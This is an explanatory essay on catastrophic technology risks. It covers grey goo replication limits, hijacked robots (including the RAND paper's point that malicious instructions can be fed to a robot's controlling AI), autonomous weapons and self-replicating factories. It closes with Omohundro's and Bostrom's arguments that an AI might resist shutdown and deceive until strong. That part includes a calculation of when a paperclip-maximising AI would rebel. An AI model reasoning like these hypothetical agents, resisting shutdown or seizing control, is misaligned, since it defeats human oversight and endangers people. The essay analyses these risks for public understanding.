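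The replicators also need the right elements. Published designs for nanomachines use eight, and sulphur is the scarcest relative to need. It makes up between 3.65 and 8 per cent of the designs by weight but only about 0.2 per cent of the human body, which Freitas used as a stand-in for life in general. He estimated that a shortage of sulphur might slow replication by a factor of up to 41, stretching the two hours to three and a half days. If all the sulphur had to come from living things, even machines of the least demanding design could never amount to more than about 5 per cent of the biomass. But sulphur scarcity is a weak safeguard, because a designer could look for materials that need less of it and soil also contains some.

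Replicators would also need a minimum speed, because plants grow back. Freitas estimated that they would have to remove somewhere between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's biomass a year to outpace regrowth.

### Waste heat

Freitas's main argument is that heat limits how fast replicators can work. Breaking molecules apart and building new ones gives off energy, and he used Drexler's estimate of 100 megajoules per kilogram of product for methods not specifically designed to save energy. Burning a kilogram of wood releases about 19 megajoules. If too many replicators work at once, their surroundings get hot enough to boil water and char the biomass they feed on.

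The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and the amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. For any chosen maximum temperature *T*, Freitas calculated the shortest time in which the replicators could complete their last doubling:

t_last = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

Here *E* is the energy the replicators release during that doubling, ε (0.97) measures how well the surface radiates, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8, and *P* is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, 1.75 × 10^17 watts. The model leaves out greenhouse gases. Without replicators, it gives an Earth temperature of 281 kelvin, or 8°C. If the limit is 285 kelvin, about four degrees warmer, the replicators can release about 10^16 watts, several hundred times the power that humanity uses. Freitas set *E* at 5 × 10^23 joules, and dividing that by 10^16 watts gives 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about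 20 months. He chose four degrees because he thought climatologists would notice that much warming immediately. Faster replicators would produce more warming and be detected sooner.

Under this limit the replicators grow unhindered for a little under two hours, until they weigh about ten million tonnes, or two millionths of all living matter. After that their total heat output cannot rise, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The 20 months cover only the last doubling. The earlier doublings together take about as long, so by his method the whole process would last more than three years. In another example, with a ceiling of 300 kelvin, he counted every doubling and got seven months.

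However, the value of *E* is too high. It is 100 megajoules per kilogram multiplied by all 5 × 10^15 kilograms of living matter, but the replicators end up weighing only 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms, and half of that already exists when the last doubling begins. Building the other half requires 6 × 10^22 joules, so the last doubling takes about ten weeks instead of 20 months, and the seven-month example shrinks to about four weeks. Freitas also estimated in the paper that burning the whole biosphere would release about 10^23 joules. *E* is five times that, so the replicators could not have got that much energy from the second half of the biosphere.

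Estimates of the world's biomass have also fallen since Freitas used a figure of 1,100 billion tonnes of carbon. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) combined hundreds of studies and estimated 550 billion tonnes, uncertain by a factor of about 1.7. Some of this is microbes deep underground, and the land surface and the sea together hold about 476 billion tonnes. Using this lower figure shortens the two hours of unlimited growth by only about a minute. But the heat-limited time is proportional to the mass, so the last doubling would take about four weeks instead of ten.

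### How wasteful would the machines be?

The time depends just as directly on the 100 megajoules. Finney objected that a designer who wanted Freitas's replicators to stay hidden would have made them save energy. Plants use 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix, and Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules was theoretically possible with chemical steps that are almost perfectly reversible. Finney noted that at 10 megajoules, the time falls from seven months to three weeks. The table gives the time for the last doubling, assuming four degrees of warming and Freitas's figure for biomass.

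| Energy released per kilogram built | Last doubling, as Freitas calculated it | Last doubling, counting only the mass built |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megajoules | 20 months | 10 weeks |
| 10 megajoules | 8 weeks | 1 week |
| 1 megajoule | 6 days | 17 hours |
| 0.1 megajoules | 14 hours | 100 minutes |

Robert Bradbury, who had commented on drafts of the paper, answered Finney that nobody knew of a process that was both fast and nearly reversible. Cells mostly let molecules drift into place, which uses little energy but takes time, and evolution has had billions of years to make them efficient. He expected early nanotechnology to be less efficient. This is a good reason to doubt the bottom row of the table, but a weaker reason to doubt the second row, which requires a replicator about four times as energy-efficient as a plant. A replicator as wasteful as Freitas's would also have trouble finishing,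 because converting 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms at 100 megajoules per kilogram would take slightly more energy than Freitas thought the biosphere contains. He acknowledged that the conversion might stop early for lack of fuel.

Replicators could cause a catastrophe without converting all the biomass. Peter McCluskey, replying to Finney on another list, suggested that they could turn a tenth of it into copies and merely chop up the rest, leaving the energy-intensive chemistry for later. He thought this might let the destruction spread ten times faster than Freitas's analysis allowed. Part of that gain repeats the same error in *E*, since Freitas's replicators convert only 23 per cent of the biomass. The rest of the gain is valid and would cut the ten weeks to about four, using Freitas's figure for biomass.

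Heat may also cause replicators to make too many errors when they copy themselves. In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship"*, Freitas later reported early calculations suggesting that the reactions for building diamond are very reliable at about 80 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, but might go wrong too often at room temperature. A factory could refrigerate the delicate steps, but a replicator foraging in a forest would have to work at the surrounding temperature, with no room inside for spare production lines or for checking each step. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008) sought funding for the study, budgeted at $30,000. Even a clear result would apply only to machines made of diamond; bacteria already copy themselves at room temperature.

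### Grey dust

One of Freitas's cases is much harder to reconcile with his conclusion. In the "grey dust" scenario, the replicators float in the air, run on sunlight and build themselves from carbon dioxide, water vapour, nitrogen and oxygen. They kill living things by blocking the light rather than by eating them.

It might be impossible to make a replicator from only carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, although those four elements make up 91 per cent of the weight of one published machine part. Freitas calculated that, if such a replicator could be made, the smallest one able to survive ultraviolet light would have a radius of 275 nanometres, most of it a graphite shield, and would copy itself in 2,750 seconds. A single machine would multiply into a dust that blocked 1 per cent of sunlight after 1.85 days and reached what he called 100 per cent opacity after 2.0 days. He thought that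 instruments could detect a 1 per cent dimming, which would leave about three and a half hours before full opacity.

Once the machines shade one another, their growth stops being exponential, and they would need another 72 days to use up the carbon dioxide. The dust would weigh only 0.085 milligrams per cubic metre of air, not much more than the ordinary dust in an industrial city.

The two days are a minimum, because Freitas ignored both the night, when solar-powered machines would stop, and the time the dust needs to spread, which from one site would be about a month. His 100 per cent opacity means that the machines' combined cross-section equals the surface of the Earth. Since many would overlap, about a third of the direct sunlight would still get through. Because the dust takes time to spread, an accidental release would darken one region long before the rest, but if an attacker released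 it in many places at once, the warning could be only hours. Freitas hoped for dust counters sensitive enough to detect a hundred-millionth of the final amount, but at this rate of growth even those would give only about fourteen hours' warning.

He proposed using some 4.4 × 10^22 defensive robots, unable to copy themselves, to unfold a mesh around the whole Earth and sink through the atmosphere, filtering out the dust in about a day. They would need to go up from a million sites, with 88 kilograms of robots at each. They would also have to find stragglers, since at 1 per cent opacity every person would have about 10,000 of the replicators in their lungs, and birds and insects would carry some too. Finney remarked that if the defenders missed any, they would have to start again, and he thought we had better hope that nobody can build such a replicator.

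Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who was then associated with the Foresight Institute, agreed with Finney and added that Freitas had been cautious in the wrong direction by assuming that one broken bond inside a machine would destroy it. That assumption is sensible for showing that a machine can work, because it makes the task harder, but it understates the danger when the aim is to estimate a threat. A machine that tolerates damage needs less shielding, so it can be smaller and copy itself faster.

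### Plankton and lichens

Another variant, "grey plankton", would first multiply on the seabed, where nobody is watching and where frozen methane and dissolved carbon dioxide hold far more carbon than all living things. The replicators would move onto land once there were enough of them. Freitas thought they would be easy to detect. He calculated that 20,000 tonnes of them, spread over the world's seabed, would be enough to warm the bottom hundred metres of water by a noticeable one degree.

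That is probably too optimistic. The heat involved is 0.005 watts per square metre, a tenth of the 0.05 that the paper elsewhere gives for the natural heat flow from the Earth's interior. That natural flow doesn't produce a warm layer of this kind, because currents mix the water. On the other hand, the plankton would be short of energy. Combining methane with carbon dioxide releases only half a megajoule per kilogram of carbon, while Freitas's replicators need 100, so the plankton would have to bring oxygen down from the surface.

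"Grey lichens" would build themselves from silicon, aluminium, iron and other elements in rock, using sunlight for energy. Even if they covered all the world's land, they would need about 2.6 years to equal the mass of living things. By then they would have converted the top centimetre of every continent. Regular soil sampling should reveal them well before that.

### Ten minutes' warning

Finney's most serious objection was that somebody could spend several months scattering billions of dormant replicators that would all activate at once. If the replicators did not limit their heat output, Finney calculated, they would need only six or seven doublings to go from an output that warms the Earth by four degrees to one that would bring it to the boiling point of water. Those doublings would take about ten minutes. Applying Freitas's formula directly gives closer to five doublings.

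However, the formula gives the temperature at which the Earth would eventually settle, and reaching it would take time. By Freitas's figures for heat capacity, heating the whole atmosphere to the boiling point of water would take two weeks at that output and several times more energy than the biosphere contains, so the oceans would not boil and the air would not get that hot. But the replicators would be sitting on the plants, and air conducts heat badly. If most of the heat stayed in the plants, they would cook in a little over an hour, so Finney was approximately right about the forests, though wrong about the planet as a whole. Because the air heats slowly, the world's average temperature would also be a poor alarm. At the four-degree output, the air would take more than three weeks to warm by that much.

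Bradbury replied to Finney that growth could never be so even, because deserts, ice and open ocean have too little food for replicators. He said satellites would detect hot spots, and a worldwide network of briefcase-sized instruments could test the air and water for the by-products of digestion. Finney answered that an attacker would target the places with the most food. He said defenders might destroy a few hundred hot spots but not a few billion, and that even the best sensors would have had nothing to detect an hour earlier.

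Finney and Bradbury agreed about the 20 months. Finney had called it absurd to suppose that replicators could eat the biosphere without anyone noticing until the temperature changed. Bradbury conceded the point and said that the paper was meant to set limits. He admitted that when he first read it, he thought 20 months was far too short and everyone was doomed, and that he changed his mind only after considering what a prepared defence could do in that time.

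### A defence that has to exist already

Freitas thought defenders would have three advantages: they could stockpile machines in advance, their machines would not need to reproduce, and it is easier to break a complicated device than to build one. He recommended infrared satellites to watch for hot spots, a long research programme on countermeasures, and a moratorium on foraging replicators. To guard against replicators that first multiplied in secret and then switched to killing, he proposed using about 10^21 robots to inspect the inside of every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year. Together the robots would fill only 1,000 cubic metres and use about ten gigawatts.

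The paper is least convincing here. As Finney observed, it assumes defenders who can inspect every cell on the planet and attackers less efficient than a green plant. A civilisation able to build such defences would have been able to build dangerous replicators long before. Bradbury disagreed strongly with Finney and pointed to the immune system, which polices the body using a few per cent of its resources and easily deals with a single streptococcus, though not with a syringe full of them. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the immune system was in place before the streptococcus arrived. Bill Joy had a different worry, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes him as calling any such shield "outlandishly dangerous" in itself.

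A defence may still be possible, since Freitas is right that fast replicators give off heat that somebody could look for. But his calculations only measure how long defenders would have to use weapons they had already developed, and most of the corrections shorten that time. In the discussion Finney started, another member of the list objected that a precise defence would take a long time to develop and debug. Bradbury did not dispute this, and suggested burning the infected regions instead, with nuclear weapons if necessary.

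## Could robots rise up against people?

In Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the robots defeat humanity. They outnumber people, governments have armed them as soldiers, and they have a printed manifesto with orders to kill everyone. Afterwards they discover that they wear out in about twenty years and do not know how to make more of themselves. The factory manager's wife has burned the only written copy of the recipe, and the robots have killed everybody who might have rediscovered it. The one man they spared is a builder, not a chemist, and cannot help them. Čapek rescues them in the last scene by having two robots fall in love, a solution that would not work for metal robots.

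In Čapek's plot, a lasting uprising requires enough robots to overpower people, a way to coordinate them, and self-sufficiency. His robots had the numbers and the coordination to exterminate humanity, but they were not self-sufficient and could not outlive it for long. A robot's dependence on people is therefore only partial protection. It would restrain a machine that planned ahead to preserve itself, but not a faulty machine or one acting for a person who did not care whether it survived.

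### The bodies that exist

Five million robots were working in factories in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed more than 600,000 new ones that year, 59 per cent of them in China. Most factory robots are arms bolted to the floor, so they cannot leave the building, though they can kill a worker who comes within reach.

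Household robots are far more numerous and far weaker. Sales of consumer robots reached almost 34.2 million in 2025, mainly for domestic jobs, according to the Federation's figures in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Businesses bought almost 250,000 professional service robots, nearly half of them to move goods.

Humanoids, robots with roughly human bodies, come closest to Čapek's, and nobody knows exactly how many exist. Counterpoint Research (2026) put worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026 at more than 22,000, almost four times as many as a year earlier. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites that figure alongside another firm's count of 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) gives Counterpoint's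 newest total, more than 38,000 for the first nine months of the year.

Sources disagree partly about what to count. The Federation counts only full-size humanoids, taller than 140 centimetres, and found that about 7,000 were sold in 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a figure more than twice as high for the same year. Fortune (2026) cites a third count, by the firm Omdia, of over 13,000. Omdia also found that the American makers Tesla and Figure had each shipped a few hundred at most.

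Driverless cars are fewer but much heavier. Waymo, the leading American operator, has about 4,000 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Small military drones are the most numerous robots that can easily kill. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025.

Most robots are vacuum cleaners and similar appliances, so the total number of robots is a poor measure of danger. There are still only tens of thousands of robots that could walk up to a house and try to open its door.

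### Outside the factory fence

A factory arm works well because engineers arrange its surroundings so that parts arrive in the same position each time and people stay out of the way. Streets and kitchens are less orderly, and robots have managed streets much better than kitchens. Waymo's cars completed more than 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). But roads have lanes, signs and rules, the company maps them beforehand, and a car has to avoid objects rather than handle them.

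A humanoid robot must keep its balance on uneven ground and grip objects that slip, bend or break, and most models have to recharge after a few hours. The Federation says most humanoid applications are still specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely. It lists reliable manipulation among the goals makers have yet to achieve.

Sales show a similar pattern. More than 60 per cent of the humanoids in Counterpoint's half-year count went to entertainment, research and producing training data, for which people typically guide robots through tasks so that AI models can learn the movements. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehouses 5 per cent, though both shares were rising. IDC (2026), another market research firm, found that over 85 per cent of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. A robot that can dance in front of a crowd has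 practised that dance, usually on a flat stage, but not chasing a frightened person through an unfamiliar house.

None of these limits is permanent. IDC expects robot shipments to pass 510,000 in 2030, and Omdia expects more than a million a year by the early 2030s. Better AI models could also improve robots that people have already bought, since the new models may run on the same hardware.

### One flaw, many robots

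In films the robots all decide to rebel. Suppose that *n* robots each have an independent chance *p* of attacking their owners on a given day. The chance that all of them do so on the same day is

P = pⁿ

If each of a thousand robots independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking somebody on a given day, the chance of all of them attacking that day would be 1 in 10^3000. On average, one robot a day would attack somebody, and its maker would recall the model. Independent faults like these would cause accidents, perhaps frequent ones, but not an uprising.

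If all thousand robots run the same software and the fault is in that software, the exponent no longer applies, and the chance that they all fail together is the chance that something triggers the fault. Robots of one model usually share their software and get their updates from one company.

A single mistake can disable many ordinary computers at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike unintentionally crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, including many in hospitals and airports, by sending out a faulty update. Cars had a near miss in 2015, when Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a moving Jeep remotely. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars stuck at dark traffic lights across the city. The cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, who received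 so many requests at once that they answered late.

Commercial robots have security flaws of the same kind. In 2024 strangers took over household vacuum cleaners in several American cities and shouted abuse at the owners through the speakers. The next year researchers reported that a flaw in several walking robots made by the Chinese company Unitree gave an attacker complete control, and that an infected robot could in principle infect others nearby. Unitree made 31 per cent of the humanoids in Counterpoint's half-year count and its rival Agibot made 43 per cent, so one serious flaw at each company could expose about three-quarters of new humanoids.

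In Čapek's play, when the factory manager hears of unrest, he plans to build robots in every country, with different colours and languages, so that they will hate each other and never unite. The plan is repulsive, but variety does limit how many machines a single flaw can affect. Variety would help less against an attacker able to find many flaws at once.

### What RAND fears

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for RAND by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), considers what might follow if robots spread widely and somebody then used artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, to hijack them. The attacker could be a person, an organised group, a hostile state or a rogue AI. The paper leaves out robots that an enemy state builds for its own army.

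A hijacker might use the familiar method of installing malicious software. But Vermeer and colleagues also expect that an attacker could feed malicious instructions to the AI that controls the robot, without changing the software. They compare the result to an insider threat, a disloyal employee who already has access. Makers will find it hard to rule this out by testing. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* acknowledges that AI-driven autonomy makes testing and human oversight more complex.

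Today, someone who seized 4,000 robots and wanted each to do something different would need many skilled operators. Robots with AGI could carry out a broad order by themselves, each adapting to whatever it found. Vermeer and colleagues warn that a population of capable robots might be "one software update or hack away" from an insurgency. RAND also included this possibility in an exercise called Robot Insurgency.

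They sort the threats by attacker and by severity:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | Stalks or threatens leaders, key staff and their families | Keeps up a campaign of violence | Insurgency by people, AI and robots | General war fought by people, AI and robots |
| Organised group | Stalks or threatens opponents | Carries out a series of assaults | Terror campaign using AI and robots | Several mass-casualty attacks |
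| Individual | Stalks people and families, extorts money | Carries out isolated or occasional assaults | One mass-casualty attack | None listed |

The table has no row for a misaligned AI, although the text treats one as capable of the same large attacks as a state, and it gives no probabilities. It is more useful as a reminder that most misuse of robots would be ordinary crime, with less risk to the criminal.

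The catastrophic example is a hypothetical attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Hijacked vehicles, robots and drones carry explosives to the area's oil and gas tanks, while others block the roads and railways. About a million people live or work within range of the fire and chemicals, and the attack disrupts a third of American container capacity. Repairs might be slow if robots had replaced the people who used to do them.

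The example is plausible in outline, but humanoids contribute very little to it. The attack relies mainly on trucks, trains and drones, and the attacker still has to obtain a large quantity of explosives. The danger is therefore less futuristic than the title suggests, because driverless vehicles are already on the roads. Controls on explosives would also stop part of the attack, even if every robot were insecure.

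### The price of a safer robot

Vermeer and colleagues arrange their remedies as a pyramid. The base is safe design, meaning that a robot that breaks down should fail gently and move somewhere harmless. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. The top layer is law: liability, compulsory standards and, for the worst combinations of abilities, bans. They also give nine examples of possible rules.

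Two of these rules would limit AGI's role in controlling robots. Robots would run on narrower AI made for their own task, and no AGI could write or download a robot's control software unless a person authorised and supervised it. Two more would block the easiest ways to gain access to a robot. Robots would accept wireless signals only from authorised sources, and would take software updates only while parked and plugged in at an approved charging station. Another rule would limit each robot's speed, strength and range of movement to what its job requires.

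The other four would help people to intervene. Authorised controllers would have an encrypted channel for steering a robot out of danger. Transmitters around places such as refineries would signal robots to stay away. A shutdown signal would make a malfunctioning robot avoid people first and important infrastructure second, then go somewhere safe to wait for repair. A beacon would broadcast each robot's position and condition to anyone nearby.

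They would also ban armed, generally capable AGI robots from all civilian use, and perhaps fully automated chains that manufacture and deliver hazardous materials. They would keep all robots, even vacuum cleaners, out of a few places such as the Oval Office.

These remedies cost money because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it worth buying. Vermeer and colleagues apply the computer-security principle that a system should have only the functions it needs. A robot that only inspects pipes, for example, would have no hands. But companies that sell humanoids hope to make one body for many jobs, and designing and building many specialised machines would probably cost more. Vermeer and colleagues do not estimate the loss. They conclude that few, if any, comprehensive restrictions would be free of regret, so they recommend rules that vary with the setting, under new institutions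 modelled loosely on those that oversee aviation.

Vermeer and colleagues fear that Chinese firms could come to supply most of the robots used in the United States, and that these could be used for spying and sabotage. But strict domestic rules might weaken the American firms that they want to strengthen. Vermeer and colleagues also suggest rules for every firm that sells robots in the United States, which would avoid some of this problem, though not in export markets.

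Some of the remedies also conflict with each other. An override channel into every robot is what a hijacker would want. A channel that can only stop robots is safer than one that can steer them, though stopping every delivery truck in a city would still do harm. Updates by cable would delay urgent software repairs, but most robots have to recharge within a day anyway, so this seems a small drawback for closing the quickest way to take over a whole fleet. The ban on AGI in robot controllers would probably require the greatest sacrifice, because makers of humanoids would have to give up the general ability they are trying to achieve, which is what justifies the humanoid body.

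### Weapons that choose their own targets

Unlike a hijacked household robot, which would have to use whatever was at hand, a weapon is already equipped to kill. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once somebody has switched it on. Simple versions have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives into it. Many warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. These systems detect machines with a distinctive signal, which is much easier than telling a soldier from a farmer.

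There is less evidence about weapons that hunt people. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that could attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any drone had killed someone autonomously. In Ukraine both sides jam radio signals, so engineers gave drones software that keeps tracking a target after the link fails. A person chooses the target and the drone completes the last stretch of the flight. Software that can recognise a tank over the last few hundred metres can also search for one, so whether a person stays involved increasingly depends on policy.

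A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack.

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Many favour banning those that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulating the rest. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement, and Russia, India and the United States have all resisted a binding treaty. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that supported further talks in New York, where no country has a veto. The Secretary-General had asked for a treaty by 2026. As of early December 2026, no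 treaty specific to these weapons is in force.

A treaty requiring a person to approve each attack would offer limited protection against an uprising. It would restrain an army that obeyed it, but whoever hijacked that army's drones could ignore it. To stop a hijacker, engineers would have to build the rule into the hardware, so that the weapon cannot fire without a signal from a separate device held by a person.

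A drone uprising would also be short, because most small attack drones fly once and destroy themselves. Ukraine's planned purchase of 4.5 million in a year comes to about 12,000 a day. Factory workers build them, and soldiers charge the batteries, fit the explosives and carry the drones to the front. Without these people, the attack would end when the drones on hand ran out.

### Robots that build robots

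Robots already help to make robots. The Japanese company Fanuc has used its own robots to build others for decades, in factories that can run for long periods with nobody inside. Tesla and Figure are planning production lines where humanoids will do some of the work, according to Counterpoint. But these plants get motors, bearings, chips and metal from thousands of other firms, all of which employ people.

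In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group in California asked how a factory could copy itself without relying on other firms. It proposed landing about 100 tonnes of machinery on the Moon to start one. Some robots would dig up lunar soil, others would extract useful elements, make parts and assemble them, and solar cells would supply the power. Within about a year, the factory would have built a copy of itself. Robert Freitas, who later calculated how fast grey goo could spread, co-edited the group's report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982).

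The group measured self-sufficiency by closure, the share of its own parts that a factory can make. It thought that 90 to 96 per cent by weight was realistic. The remainder, which it called vitamin parts, included microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, and these would come from Earth. A few per cent sounds unimportant, but it changes the form of the growth. If a factory weighs *M* tonnes, makes a fraction *c* of itself, and suppliers can send *I* tonnes of parts a year, then the number of new factories in a year can be no more than

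I / ((1 − c)M)

With 96 per cent closure, each new 100-tonne factory needs 4 tonnes of imported parts, so importing 100 tonnes a year limits growth to 25 new factories a year. A population that began with one factory and doubled every year would reach this limit in the sixth year, when doubling would require 32 new factories. After that, it would add 25 a year however large it became, and it would stop growing if the imports stopped. Čapek's robots were similarly unable to multiply because they lacked the recipe for making more robots.

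In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, suppose that AI has already automated mental work. At first the AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and the robots and factories together copy themselves about once a year. Eventually nanotechnology might shorten the doubling time to days or weeks.

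A simple model shows what a doubling time of one year demands. Let a dollar's worth of machinery produce *q* dollars' worth of goods in a year, let *s* be the share of those goods that goes into more machinery, and let *d* be the share of machinery that wears out. The doubling time in years is then

T = ln 2 / (sq − d)

In rich countries a dollar of capital, buildings included, yields roughly 33 cents of output a year. If all output went into new capital and 5 per cent of the stock wore out each year, the stock would double in about two and a half years. For it to double in one year, each dollar would have to yield 74 cents, a little over twice as much. Robots that worked day and night instead of a forty-hour week might achieve that, at least where machines sit idle for lack of labour. A year is therefore a defensible estimate for an economy devoted entirely to growth, but an economy that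 also had to feed and house eight billion people would double more slowly.

The table compares these doubling times with grey goo's. Counterpoint expects makers to ship roughly 50,000 humanoids in 2026, and seventeen doublings would turn that number into 6.5 billion.

| What multiplies | Doubling time | Time for 17 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas's smallest replicator | 100 seconds | 28 minutes |
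| Drexler's replicator | 1,000 seconds | 4.7 hours |
| NASA's lunar factory, or Forethought's robot factories | About 1 year | About 17 years |
| Factory robots at their 2025 growth rate of 9 per cent | 8 years | 137 years |

Humanoid shipments have recently doubled about every six months, but people are building those robots, and small numbers are easy to double.

Robots would thus give far more warning than grey goo. The warning might do less good than it seems, though, because people would keep ordering robots and, unlike with grey goo, nobody would want to stop them multiplying. By the time anyone had reason to worry, robots might be doing much of the farming and transport.

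### Chips, mines, power and repairs

Sceptics of fast robot growth usually start with the difficulty of making chips. A modern chip plant costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. The most advanced chips also require printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make, each with more than 100,000 parts. A robot factory could not reproduce this industry as a sideline. But a robot does not need many advanced chips. Manufacturers make over a billion smartphones a year, each with an advanced processor, so existing plants could probably supply a very large number of robots for as long as people kept the plants running. The chip supply would therefore limit robots much more if they turned against people than if they cooperated.

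Mining is slow for different reasons. The International Energy Agency found that new mines took more than sixteen years on average to go from discovery to production. Much of that time is spent on exploration, permits and finance. A determined government could shorten those stages, but digging the mine and building the refinery would still take years. Robots' electric motors also commonly use magnets made from rare-earth metals, and China refines most of the world's supply.

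Energy looks like less of an obstacle, at least for running the robots. If a billion humanoids each used 500 watts around the clock, they would need 500 gigawatts, about a seventh of the world's present electricity output. Making them would take more, because smelting metal and producing chips use a lot of power. New power stations would also need the same mines and factories as everything else.

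Repair gets the least attention and may be the hardest job for robots to take over. Joints wear, cables fray and hands break, and a repairer has to diagnose faults that nobody expected, often in a cramped and dirty place. The robots of 2026 are weakest at this kind of unstructured work. If a tenth of a rebel robot force failed each year and the force could neither repair nor replace the failures, half would be gone in under seven years, whereas Čapek gave his robots a lifespan of about twenty years.

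## Would a dangerous AI have to be malevolent?

An AI could do just as much damage without malice as with it. A capable system might hurt people out of malice, indifference, obedience or error, and its goal would be different in each case. Čapek's robots resent the people who made them, and many later stories give dangerous computers a similar resentment.

A malicious AI aims at harm for its own sake. In Harlan Ellison's story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* (1967), a military computer exterminates humanity except for five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. An indifferent AI aims at something else and harms people because they are in its way, as a road crew destroys an anthill. An obedient AI harms people because a user told it to, so any malice is the user's.

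An AI may also do harm by mistake. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on high clouds for American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that the alarm was false. If a machine had controlled the response as well as the warning, it might have started a nuclear war while trying to do what its makers wanted. Better information would have prevented that mistake, but it would not stop an indifferent AI, which might go on killing people even if its information about them was accurate.

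Films about dangerous AI rely less on malice than their reputation suggests. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills most of its crew, but only after learning that they plan to disconnect it, as Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* recounts. Skynet, in the *Terminator* films, also attacks when its operators try to switch it off. Film-makers added the menacing voice, but researchers take the motive of avoiding shutdown seriously. People who expect an AI takeover mostly fear an indifferent AI, and many also worry that people will misuse obedient ones.

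### The case for fearing indifference

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early and influential version of the argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008). In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he illustrated it with a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot can't win games while it is off, so it has a reason to resist anyone who tries to turn it off. More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to break into other machines and copy itself onto them. Omohundro thought that without very careful design it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

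The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which the steps below follow. In this argument, an AI "has a goal" if its choices consistently steer towards some result, whether or not it feels anything.

1. Almost any goal can go with high intelligence. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a system could apply that skill to curing malaria or to counting grains of sand. He does not have to deny that moral truths exist, because a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever it takes to grasp them or be moved by them.
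2. A few means serve most goals. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom's list has five items: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, acquiring better technology and acquiring resources.
3. A sufficiently intelligent agent will work this out, and will often act on it. Omohundro called the resulting tendencies drives. Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an urge. Nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, though people with all sorts of goals have reason to do it.
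4. People use the resources and can interfere with the agent's plans, by switching it off or by giving it different goals.

So a capable agent may have reason to push people aside, or kill them, without any ill will. Gallow, a critic of the argument, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the conclusion: the AI neither hates nor loves people, but they are made of atoms it could use for something else.

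Bostrom adds that good behaviour would not prove such an agent safe. While it is weak, cooperating with people may be the best way to achieve its goals. If its situation changes so that it would do better without them, he expects its conduct to take "a sinister turn".

### Paperclips

Bostrom's best-known example dates from 2003. A company puts a very capable AI in charge of a factory and gives it one goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. At first the company is pleased, because the AI finds cheaper wire and faster machines. But the goal has no upper limit. When the company has enough paperclips and wants to stop, the AI has a reason to prevent it, because stopping would mean fewer paperclips.

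Yudkowsky's remark about atoms is misleading here. A human body contains about four grams of iron, so all eight billion people would yield some 32,000 tonnes of paperclips. The world's steelworks produce that much steel in about nine minutes. The AI would have far more to gain from the steelworks, mines and electricity, and from making sure nobody could turn it off.

Whether it would attack also depends on its chance of winning. Suppose it can expect *C* paperclips if it goes on cooperating, *S* paperclips if it seizes control, and none if it tries and fails. An agent that cares only about the expected number of paperclips will try if its chance of success, *p*, satisfies

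p > C / S

If the factory would make a million tonnes of paperclips in its lifetime, *C* is 10^12. With a century of the world's steel, at about 1.9 billion tonnes a year, *S* would be about 1.9 × 10^17. The AI would then rebel even if its chance of success were one in 190,000.

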